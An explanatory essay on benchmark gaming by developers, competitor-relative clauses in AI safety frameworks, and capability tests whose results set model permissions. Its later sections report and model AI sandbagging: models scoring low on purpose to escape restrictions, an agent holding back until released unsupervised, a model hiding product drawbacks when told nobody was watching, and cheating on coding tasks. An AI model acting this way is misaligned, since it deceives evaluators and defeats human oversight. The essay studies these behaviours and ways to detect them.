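A developer can use private testing to choose the variant that does best on a leaderboard, and can also train a model for the test itself. A model that has practised on thousands of multiple-choice science questions will probably score higher on a benchmark full of them, even if it is no more useful for anything else. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They distinguish it from training on the test's own questions, which they consider malpractice. Still, it makes scores hard to compare, because a higher score may come from better preparation rather than a better model.

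Older machine-learning benchmarks came with a fixed training set that every entrant had to use. Benchmarks for language models usually supply only the test, so each developer decides how much to prepare for it. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats that decision as a game between developers.

### Why neither developer can settle

In the game, every model has a fixed true quality. The organiser announces how it will run the test, and the developers then simultaneously choose how much to spend on training for that benchmark. Each developer gets a reward that depends only on its model's rank, minus what the developer spent.

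Suppose model A would score 60 without special training and model B would score 58. First place is worth 10 and second place nothing, minus 1 for each point that special training adds. Scores are whole numbers, and ties go to A.

| Move | A's score | B's score | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither developer tunes | 60 | 58 | A |
| B's developer tunes | 60 | 61 | B |
| A's developer answers | 61 | 61 | A |
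| They carry on until A reaches 67 | 67 | 67 | A |
| B's developer gives up | 67 | 58 | A |
| A's developer cuts back | 60 | 58 | A |

B's developer gives up because reaching 68 would cost 10, the whole prize. A's developer is then paying 7 for a lead it would have anyway, so it cuts back. B's developer can then win 10 by spending 3, so the race starts again.

The table shows that no pair of choices is an equilibrium, because one developer could always gain by changing its choice. It isn't a forecast of what developers would do month by month, because those in the game choose only once. Real developers can't get back what they have spent on training, but they face the same choice again with each new model.

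If a point costs 4, B's developer never starts tuning, because the three points it needs would cost 12. This depends on the leaderboard reporting whole-number scores. If it reported decimals, B would need barely more than two points, at a cost of just over 8, and tuning would be worthwhile as long as a point cost less than 5.

### When the race would stop

Chen and colleagues assume that a better model scores higher after the same amount of training, that each extra step of training adds no more to the score than the one before, and that scores eventually level off. They also assume that catching up doesn't get easier for a weaker model at higher scores, and that training doesn't get cheaper as a developer does more of it.

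Under these assumptions, any equilibrium ranks the models by true quality. Suppose a weaker model finished above a stronger one. Its developer must have found it worthwhile to tune the model from the stronger model's score up to its own final score. The stronger model's developer could make the same gain with no more effort, so it would do so too, and the original outcome wasn't an equilibrium.

In equilibrium, no developer spends anything on tuning either, provided that ties never favour the weaker model. The developer in last place would still be last without tuning, so it has no reason to pay for it. Once it stops, the developer above it can keep its place without tuning, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to the top.

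An equilibrium exists only if, for every two neighbouring models, overtaking would cost the lower model's developer at least as much as it would gain by moving up. A large prize for first place easily breaks this condition. If ten places were worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, moving up one place would gain only 1, and B's developer wouldn't pay 3 for it. But an organiser can't set these rewards when they come from customers and publicity. The condition is also likely to fail when scores are close together, as on an old benchmark that the leading models have nearly mastered or a new one that nearly all of them fail.

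Chen and colleagues say in their abstract that current benchmarks create games with no equilibrium. Their theorem is narrower, because its conclusion depends on how much a higher place is worth compared with the cost of reaching it. They don't estimate what places on real leaderboards are worth, so it is unclear how many benchmarks have this problem.

The proofs also cover only developers who settle on a definite amount of training. If developers can randomise, the example has an equilibrium even when a point costs 1, but the ranking is unreliable. Suppose scores can take any value. B's developer leaves its model at 58 a fifth of the time and otherwise picks a target between 60 and 68, with every value equally likely. A's developer leaves its model at 60 a fifth of the time and otherwise picks a target the same way. Neither could do better on average by changing its plan. B, the weaker model,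 then takes first place 48% of the time, and the developers together spend an average of 8 competing for a prize of 10.

### Giving every model the same preparation

In the proposed repair, tune-before-test, the organiser trains every model on the same data for the benchmark before scoring them. Models that had not been tuned for the benchmark catch up, while those that had been heavily tuned gain little from more of the same training.

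Suppose the ceiling is 80 for model A's score and 79 for model B's, and each round of training closes half the distance between a model's score and its ceiling. First place is still worth 10, and a developer now pays 10 for each extra round.

| Rounds given by the organiser | A's score | B's score | Extra rounds B needs to pass A | Cost to B's developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 58.0 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
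| 1 | 70.0 | 68.5 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 77.5 | 76.4 | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 78.8 | 77.7 | 2.39 | 23.9 |
| 5 | 79.4 | 78.3 | B can't pass A | – |

After four rounds, tuning costs B's developer more than the prize, and after five, A is above B's ceiling. The gap between the models shrinks from 2 points to about 1, but closing it becomes far more expensive because neither model has easy gains left.

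Chen and colleagues prove that additional tuning by the organiser never makes it easier for one developer to overtake another. Once the organiser has done enough tuning, the only pure-strategy equilibrium is for no developer to tune further, and the resulting ranking of the models is correct. The organiser's best choice is the smallest amount of tuning that achieves this.

Joint low effort was a problem in the contests described earlier because the organiser wanted more work. Here the organiser wants developers to do less of the work that only improves benchmark scores. In the game, each model's quality is fixed, so the results don't show whether tune-before-test would lead developers to spend the money they save on building better models.

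### Five Qwen models and 384,668 steps

To test their assumptions, Chen and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on nine benchmarks. They used size as a stand-in for true quality. Their main example is Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Larger models scored higher after the same training, and the gains from extra training shrank.

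They then fitted a curve to each model's scores and calculated how many further training steps, of eight examples each, a developer would need to change the order of any two models. Without any tuning by the evaluator, 18 steps would be enough. After the evaluator had tuned every model for 3,000 steps, changing the order would take at least 384,668 more, or about 3 million examples.

The figure of 384,668 steps is extrapolated from curves measured over 3,000 steps, to almost 130 times that length. Such estimates are very sensitive to small errors near a ceiling. In the constructed example, one more round by the organiser changed the required improvement from difficult to impossible, and a slightly wrong estimate of B's ceiling could do the same. The sharp rise in difficulty is therefore more believable than the exact figure.

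The models were also unusually easy to tell apart. Each was at least twice as large as the next largest, and they all came from the same developer, so their preparation was probably similar. Rival developers' best models may be much closer in quality and have very different training histories.

Much less tuning might be enough. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a higher place were worth 1,000 steps of training, the organiser would need only about 4 steps of tuning to deter overtaking in the hardest case. Their formula leaves out a constant factor, so this is a rough guide at best.

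### Does the same preparation produce the same ranking?

The method comes from Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They compared 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, before and after training each model separately for each benchmark.

Before training, two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average. (Kendall's tau was 0.52, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.) After training, the share rose to about 88% (tau 0.76). Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, which might be expected to agree anyway, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

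These results suggest that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from uneven preparation. They don't show that developers tuned their models strategically, since a model's general training data may have contained more of one kind of question. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks where training gave odd results, for example because more than a fifth of the models didn't improve. On a benchmark like that, an organiser couldn't rely on tuning to prepare models equally.

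The results also bear on the game's assumption that quality is one-dimensional. A single underlying factor explained 70% of the variation in scores before training and 86% afterwards. Chen and colleagues say the game can handle several abilities if each benchmark combines them with its own fixed weights. But then one model can be truly better than another on one benchmark and worse on a different one, so there is no single correct ranking.

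Even if the ranking is right, tune-before-test measures only how good a model can become after training for a task. This is useful to a company that plans to adapt a model to its own work, but someone who will use the model as it comes needs to know how well it performs now. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both measures.

### Practical obstacles

The organiser needs to be able to train the models, which is a serious obstacle with closed ones because some companies don't let customers train them or make it difficult. If a company trains its own model for the test, the organiser has to trust that it used only the agreed data. Zhang and colleagues argue that wider use of the method would encourage companies to make their models easier to train. That would probably happen only if customers cared about the resulting rankings, and a ranking without many of the strongest models may not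 attract much attention.

Training also makes every evaluation more expensive. Zhang and colleagues tried three training settings for each model on each benchmark, for a total of nearly 4,400 training runs. They suggest organisers could save money by using fewer benchmarks, since the rankings agree more closely after training.

Many benchmarks no longer come with training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to tune models without it. The organiser trains each model on one example from the benchmark, then uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for its better answers, on the remaining questions. In the reported tests, this brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together. Because the final score uses the same questions, the paper includes a check on questions the models hadn't practised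 on.

The game also assumes that developers know exactly how good their rivals' models are, which is unlikely in practice because a published score mixes quality with preparation. Suppose an extra point costs 4 and B's developer knows only that A would score 58 or 62, with equal probability. Buying one point gives B first place half the time, which is worth 5 on average, so B's developer tunes its model. It wouldn't if it knew that A would score 60. An organiser who set the amount of tuning as if developers had full information could therefore set it too low.

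Chance also moves scores, typically by about 1.3 points for a score near 80% on a test of 1,000 questions. That is more than the gap between A and B after four rounds. Tuning would have made it unprofitable to buy first place, but B could still get there by luck, so the organiser might also need a longer test.

Finally, all preparation in the game is of one kind, so a step by the organiser uses up gains that a developer might have made. But a developer that prepared differently, such as by teaching its model to learn unusually fast from the organiser's data, could still gain an advantage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tune-before-test may not separate a model's general ability from its ability to adapt during the evaluation.

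### How win rates steer investment

Rankings also influence which abilities developers work on. Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, study users who can pick a different model for each task but sometimes pick the wrong one. They show that competing for win rate, which is how often users choose a model, can push developers to make similar models when users would be better off with specialized ones.

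In one of their examples, an existing model gives users a value of 5 on each of two tasks. A newcomer can divide a total value of 12 between the tasks. The win rates below are theirs, and the other figures follow from their formulas.

| The newcomer's value on the two tasks | Average win rate | Average value to users | Average of win rate × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 8.5 | 6.0 |

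A developer that wants the highest win rate makes a slightly better all-rounder. Users would gain much more from a specialist, because they could use the old model for the other task. This result holds only if the newcomer is strong enough. With only 8 to divide between the tasks, an even split would give a win rate of 27% and specialising would give 48%, so the developer would specialise anyway.

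Developers of existing models have a similar incentive to work on the same tasks as each other. When only two models compete, one gains the share of users that the other loses. If users split evenly on coding but choose one model 90% of the time for writing, a small improvement on coding moves more users than the same improvement on writing. This holds for both developers, so both work on coding.

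Donahue and Raghavan propose a weighted win rate, which multiplies how often users pick a model by how much value it gives them. This favours the specialist, as the last column of the table shows. They prove that the weighted rate leaves users better off whenever a newcomer is strong enough that the plain win rate would lead it to spread its effort.

With more realistic limits, the specialist is less extreme. In a test based on a benchmark of 13 tasks, each scored out of 10, the best newcomer under the plain win rate scored between about 6 and 10 on every task. Under the weighted version, the best newcomer scored 10 on twelve tasks and 0 on the other.

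The weighted win rate can still reward improvements that harm users. Suppose one model is worth 5 to users and the other improves from 1 to 4. Users now choose the weaker model by mistake 27% of the time instead of 2%, so the average value they get falls from 4.9 to 4.7, yet the weaker model's developer earns a higher score. To use the method, an organiser would also have to ask people to rate each answer, which is harder than comparing answers. Specialist models are less helpful to someone who can afford only one model.

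### What Arena's records show

Raman and colleagues are less pessimistic about similarity. In their theory, developers that are good at producing different abilities can keep specialising while competing on the same leaderboard. In one example with two developers, each is four times as effective as the other at improving one ability, and each invests only in the ability it is better at improving.

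However, shared weights can override such differences. In another example, one ability counts for 65% of the result and the other for 35%. The two developers work in very different ways, but both end up with models that are strong almost entirely in the ability with the larger weight. An organiser can therefore change what developers work on by changing the weights. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) examines how to choose the weights when two identical laboratories race for first place. Since both laboratories spend effort but users get only the winner's model, the best weights are set as if an improvement were worth half its actual value to users.

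Raman and colleagues analysed Arena scores for 422 models between March 2024 and September 2026. They adjusted the scores for each developer's overall strength and each category's general difficulty. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was relatively strong or relatively weak in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, were consistently better at creative writing than their overall strength would suggest. These differences grew at first and later shrank, but didn't disappear.

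Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. For every additional 10 points a model trailed the best rival in a category, its successor tended to gain 4.8 more points there. Noise can produce part of such a pattern, because a model with an unluckily low score looks further behind and its successor then seems to catch up. Raman and colleagues checked and found that noise alone didn't explain the result.

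Overall, the field has become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between first and tenth place shrank by 53%, and the gap between first and fiftieth by 66%. Use has also become less concentrated. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure gives more weight to developers with larger shares of use.

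Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused any of this. Developers could have converged because they read the same research or bought similar data. Whatever the cause, smaller gaps make it easier to overtake the next model. If leaderboard places are worth as much as before, Chen and colleagues' condition for a stable outcome has become harder to meet, and developers have more reason to tune for the test.

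## Tests in which a low score or a less careful rival brings lighter obligations

Developers tune models for benchmarks because a higher ranking brings customers and publicity. Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, instead give developers a reason to score low. A high score may oblige them to add costly safeguards or delay a release, and it may limit what the model is allowed to do. Some of these obligations are pooled, meaning that they also depend on how capable or careful other developers are.

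### Risk measured against a rival's model

Companies that build the most capable models often assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. The baseline may be a world without AI, the models available in 2023, or the company's own previous model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the British research nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined a less usual baseline, a competitor's model. It found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this baseline, explicitly or implicitly.

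A company can argue that relaxing its safeguards would add little risk if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator with this argument after a competitor had caused more deaths.

The clauses of four companies differ in what a rival's model can change:

| Company | Date of the text | What a rival's model can affect |
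|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | The safeguards required for a dangerous capability |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | How strongly the company protects a model from theft |
| Meta | February 2025 | Whether a model counts as a critical risk at all |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Whether to go ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high |

OpenAI's clause applies when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to use it only if it rigorously confirms that the situation has changed, publicly announces the adjustment, judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

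Google DeepMind's clause mainly concerns security. Under it, the company may lower the protection of a model whose capabilities aren't meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This is probably the easiest kind of clause to defend, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download.

Under Meta's rule, which is the broadest, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Suppose Meta and a rival each have a model that could help a terrorist carry out an attack, and the two models are equally helpful. Each company could say the attack would happen anyway with the other's model, so neither model would count as critical.

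Williams and colleagues compare such arguments to a legal case about asbestos. A worker spends time in five mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause the disease. Each owner can say that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet some courts would hold all of them liable. A company that recognises a risk and later weakens its safeguards may be especially vulnerable to liability, because it can't claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

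### How Anthropic's policy changed

In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

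Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced this arrangement. It lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to apply whatever other companies do, and separately a stricter set that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't commit to following the stricter set if other companies don't.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, adds duties for decisions that rely on marginal risk. If the company judges industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, it must explain what it knows about their models and safeguards and how this affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the risk report must be approved by both the board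 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summed up the change as the end of a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models if someone else did it first. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who had pushed for the change, notes that earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it.

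### How small steps add up

Suppose five developers each have a model with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe by escaping its developer's control. Weaker safeguards would save money but raise that chance to 1%. One developer weakens its safeguards, and the others follow one at a time. The table assumes the risks are independent.

| Developers with weaker safeguards | Total yearly risk | Added by the latest developer | Increase over the previous total |
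|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.9 points | 180% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.9 points | 64% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 0.9 points | 39% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 0.9 points | 28% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.9 points | 21% |

Every developer adds about the same amount, but each addition looks smaller than the last because the total has grown. If they all consider an increase of less than one point acceptable, nobody breaks the rule, but total risk rises almost tenfold. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, in which one careless company causes many others to lower their safeguards at once.

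A condition like OpenAI's requires a company to stay more protective than its careless rival, but the difference can be small. If the four followers each stop at 0.9% instead of 1%, the total is still 4.5%.

A limit on total risk would work better. If the developers agreed never to let it pass 2%, the second one to weaken its safeguards would break the limit. But they would need a shared estimate of the total, and absolute risk is much harder to measure than a difference between two models. They would also have to decide who may use the room below the limit, which in this example goes to the first careless developer.

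### When a second careless model adds nothing

The argument for lightening a developer's obligations when a rival is less careful is stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents. An attacker may need only one unguarded model, so a second may make no difference. Accidents, such as harmful health advice, become more common as more people use poorly protected models.

Even for misuse, the argument depends on attackers finding the weakest model and being able to use it. Suppose 100 people want to build a weapon. Forty know about the careless company's model and use it, which gives each a 10% chance of success. The other sixty use a better-known model whose safeguards limit each person's chance to 1%. On average, 4.6 attackers succeed. If the better-known company lowers its safeguards to match the careless company's, the average rises to 10, even though its model is no more dangerous than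 one that was already available.

Attackers may also combine models. One might be better at planning and another at laboratory work, so the two together would help more than either alone. Williams and colleagues think using two risky models would probably give attackers some extra benefit.

A company also has to know what its rivals' models can do and how well they are protected. Developers struggle to judge this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Outsiders know less, because companies may keep some safeguards secret or exaggerate their models' capabilities.

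The more rivals a company checks, the more likely it is to make a mistake. Suppose it checks four careful rivals and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging each one careless. If one careless rival is enough to trigger the clause, the company will wrongly use it 34% of the time. The mistake also saves the company money, so it has little reason to look for it.

### The case for comparing with rivals

Safeguards take time and money, and a company may ask why it should adopt measures that don't make the world appreciably safer. Anthropic argues more broadly that if one developer paused to improve safety while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

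The argument depends on whether a careful company reduces risk more by staying near the front than it adds by relaxing its safeguards. In the example of five developers, relaxing adds 0.9 points. The world is slightly safer if the company's research and influence reduce the total by 1 point, but slightly more dangerous if they reduce it by only 0.8. Nobody can estimate these effects precisely enough to tell the two cases apart, and the company making the estimate benefits if the result favors relaxing. Anthropic requires its board and the trust to approve such decisions, which involves more people but doesn't give them better data.

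Being careful may also put companies at less of a competitive disadvantage than they fear. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff and prepare a company for later regulation.

### The European definition of the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce the serious risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. A model can fall into this class by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

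Read literally, this definition rewards staying just behind the leader. If the leading model scores 80 and a second model scores 78, only the leader matches the most advanced model. If a third company then releases a model that scores 90, the former leader no longer meets the definition either, although it is as dangerous as before. However, the Act refers to the most advanced models in the plural, so a regulator could reasonably count several near the top.

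The Act also sets a fixed threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). A developer just behind the leaders has probably passed that threshold too. The developer may still argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and a comparison with stronger models could support that argument. The European Commission can also classify a model as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, including how many people and businesses use it.

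Each test can cover models that the other misses. A developer may build a very capable model with little computing power, for example by training it on a larger model's answers. That model would fall below the fixed figure for computing power but would still be covered by the comparison with leading models. A large model that trails the leaders may fall outside the comparison, but the presumption would still apply because its computing power exceeds the fixed figure.

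Staying behind on purpose would rarely make commercial sense. If the extra duties cost 20 million euros a year and a weaker model would lose the developer 100 million in sales, it will prefer to lead. The comparison seems more likely to affect how developers measure their models. A developer could keep its best model but make little effort to bring out its full abilities in regulators' tests. This is an inference from the wording, and nobody seems to have documented a developer doing either.

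Comparing models with each other keeps up with technical progress, whereas a fixed figure goes out of date. Comparison also cancels out changes that affect everyone. This was useful in the contests between workers described earlier, but it hides the danger when every model becomes better at designing weapons.

The Act does not make clear how far companies may judge their own risks against those of competitors. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI seems to allow this comparison for security measures when the competitor's model is openly available. They found it less clear whether companies may also use the comparison to relax their safety measures.

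Anthropic's policy also removes an obligation when a rival is close. The company promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise may also not apply if Anthropic lacks evidence about its rivals. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether the commitment applies.

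### Permissions that depend on a test score

A score can also decide what an AI system may do, such as how much money it may spend or which computers it may use. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) treat such a deployment policy as a mechanism, a rule announced in advance that turns test results into permissions, and ask when a capable system would gain by scoring low.

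Their answer relies on the fact that a high score proves a model has at least that much ability. A low score proves much less, because a model that can solve hard problems can fail them on purpose.

A model "gains" only in the sense that it acts as if it preferred more freedom. It doesn't need to understand the policy. Bergemann and colleagues note that selection could have the same effect, because developers retrain or remove models they catch misbehaving and keep those that escape detection.

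This example applies their formulas to spending limits. An organisation lets a model spend money on projects. The right amount for a project is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, and only the model learns what it is. A weak model can't spend more than $80,000 and tends to spend $10,000 too much. A strong model can spend any amount and tends to spend $40,000 too much.

The best limit for the strong model is $60,000. With that limit, it spends exactly $60,000 whenever the right amount is above $20,000, and $60,000 is the average of the right amounts between $20,000 and $100,000. The weak model's best limit would be $90,000, but it can't spend more than $80,000, so a limit of $80,000 doesn't restrict it. The table shows the average squared error, with spending in thousands of dollars, if the two kinds of model are equally common.

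| Policy | Weak model's limit | Strong model's limit | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation knows which model it has | $80,000 | $60,000 | 423 |
| A low score earns $80,000 and a high score $60,000, so the strong model scores low | $80,000 | $80,000 | 490 |
| Both get the same limit | $71,000 | $71,000 | 468 |

Giving a higher limit to models that fail the test produces the worst result, because the strong model can fail deliberately to get that limit. The policy would be best if the strong model did not do this. Under a common limit, the strong model gains nothing by failing. The organisation then does better, but it restricts the weak model unnecessarily.

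Bergemann and colleagues prove that a schedule of limits gives models no reason to hide ability if and only if the limit never falls as the score rises. If more capable models are also more biased, the best such schedule does no better than giving every model the same limit without a test.

If more capable models are less biased, the problem disappears. Suppose the weak model overspends by $40,000 and the strong one by $10,000, so their best limits are $60,000 and $90,000. The strong model has an incentive to get the higher limit and can do so by showing its true ability, which the weak model can't match. The organisation does as well as if it had known their abilities from the start.

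In this part of the theory, the organisation knows how bias changes with capability. Nobody has established whether real models become more or less biased as they become more capable, so an organisation would have to choose a policy without knowing which example applies.

### Holding back until the tests end

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models a longer evaluation as a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. Evaluators give the agent points for dangerous behaviour and withdraw it if its running total reaches a limit. If the total stays below the limit throughout the evaluation, they release the agent without supervision.

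The model uses a worst case for the agent's aims, because the points that measure danger are also the agent's reward. In the simulations, the agent takes 50 tests and chooses among five options in each. The most dangerous option earns 78.4 points on average, and the safest earns 2.4.

Suppose one test remains, the agent has 150 points, and the limit is 200. The published probabilities give it a 10% chance of staying below the limit with the most dangerous option and a 97% chance with the safest. Suppose also that release brings 100 more rounds at 78.4 points each, or 7,840 points in total. If the agent reaches the limit, it loses both those future points and the 150 it already has. The dangerous option is therefore worth about 650 points on average from here on, and the safe one about 7,600, so the agent holds back even though it prefers dangerous behaviour.

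With a limit of 200 points, the simulated agent soon switched mostly to the safest option. With a limit of 1,000, it usually behaved as dangerously as it could for the first five to ten tests and then held back.

Dyer and colleagues also tested whether an evaluator could tell such an agent from an incapable one by comparing how probable the observed scores would be for each. With a limit of 500 points, the method separated the two almost perfectly, because the capable agent used up much of its allowance while the incapable one rarely scored. With a limit of 100 points and 100 rounds after release, it was almost useless.

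The second result comes from a very strict limit. Under the published probabilities, an agent that always chose the safest option would still reach 100 points in more than half of evaluations. An evaluator who withdrew so many harmless models would probably raise the limit. A broader weakness is that the method requires the evaluator to know the agent's options and how an incapable agent would behave. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated agent might also try to evade the method.

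They suggest keeping the agent unaware of how strict the limit is and how much freedom it could have after release. This may be hard when companies publish their safety policies, which may end up in models' training data.

### What models have done in experiments

Bergemann and colleagues cite several experiments, beginning in 2024, in which language models deliberately scored lower after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions or to the removal of the ability. They also cite evidence that models can do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their scores on general benchmarks, and that some countermeasures fail to reveal the hidden abilities. Separate studies, described earlier, found models holding back during training.

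These findings show that models can respond to the incentive. They are weaker evidence about ordinary evaluations, where nobody tells the model what will happen if it does well. A model might work this out, since models can often distinguish a test from real use. But in *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) found that, without special preparation, none of 13 open-weight models reliably misbehaved only when they thought nobody was watching. Their study concerned hidden misbehaviour, so it doesn't directly measure how often models hide abilities.

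Developers have a similar incentive when they test their own models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one justification for the new policy was that the old one discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is an admission that the incentive existed, not evidence that Anthropic understated what its models could do.

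### When permissions have to shrink

The most direct fix is to ensure that a higher score never reduces what a model may do. This suits abilities that make a model more useful without making it much more dangerous. For example, a model that shows it can check its own calculations could get a higher spending limit.

When a test measures a dangerous ability, it isn't safe to guarantee that a higher score will never reduce a model's permissions. An evaluator who finds that a model can help design a biological weapon can't reward that result with fewer restrictions. The only safe way to keep that guarantee would be to restrict every model as tightly as the dangerous one.

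Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the test finds hidden abilities. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, safeguards cost 10 million dollars per model, and releasing the dangerous model without them would cause an average of 500 million in harm. Protecting all ten costs 100 million. Protecting only a model that the test identifies as dangerous costs 10 million if the test is right, but leads to an average of 500 million in harm if the test misses the dangerous model.

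| Chance that the test finds the dangerous model | Expected cost of protecting only that model |
|---|---|
| 70% | $157 million |
| 80% | $108 million |
| 90% | $59 million |

With these numbers, relying on the test is cheaper only if it finds the dangerous model at least 82% of the time. A model or developer that hides the ability lowers that chance, so an organiser who expects hiding should apply the safeguards more widely.

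### Tests that don't depend on cooperation

When permissions have to shrink, the evaluator needs ways to reveal abilities that the model or its developer might conceal. Dyer and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers added small random changes to models' internal numbers, and some models they had set up to underperform then scored higher. Such changes would be more likely to worsen an ordinary weakness than improve it, so a higher score suggests that the model had been concealing an ability.

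Haroen and colleagues developed another method, aimed at hidden behaviour. They trained models on invented documents supporting a claim that nobody was monitoring a conversation. In one test, they instructed the model Kimi K2.6 to pursue sales and conceal that goal. When a message claimed that monitoring was off, the model withheld a product's drawbacks from a customer in 11% of conversations before the training and 90% afterwards. Without such a message, its behaviour changed only slightly.

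The method sometimes changes the original behaviour. In a set of coding tasks, cheating under active monitoring rose from 3% to 32% after the training, so some of the cheating may have come from the training itself. The training also often damaged the models' reasoning, and the researchers had to add a step to correct this. They treat their results as lower bounds because a model that still behaves well may not have believed the documents.

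Both methods require access to the model's internal numbers or the ability to train it, so an outside evaluator needs the developer's help to test a closed model. If the developer runs the test, it can choose a weak method and report the low score that results, so the tester's independence matters as much as the technique. Anthropic requires outside review of some of its risk reports and excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company. However, a reviewer who only reads a report can't discover an ability that the company's tests failed to bring out.

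### Fixed standards for every developer

A fixed standard removes the advantage of having a careless rival. A developer can still gain by scoring just below the threshold, so the standard depends on tests that can detect hidden abilities.

A regulator can keep the standard up to date by reviewing it on dates set in advance. It should base each revision on evidence about harm and defences, because raising the threshold whenever the leading models improve would again make the standard depend on other models. It can lower the requirements when new defences make an ability less dangerous, but not simply because more companies have released models that have it.

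If only one company follows a standard, a less careful competitor can still overtake it, which is the problem Anthropic describes. Anthropic thinks its recommendations would probably work best if third parties judged the safety case of every relevant developer. Until such a system exists, a company that wants to keep a clause about competitors could let an independent body decide when the clause applies. The company could still respond to a careless rival, but it would no longer decide for itself whether that rival's conduct allows it to spend less on safety.
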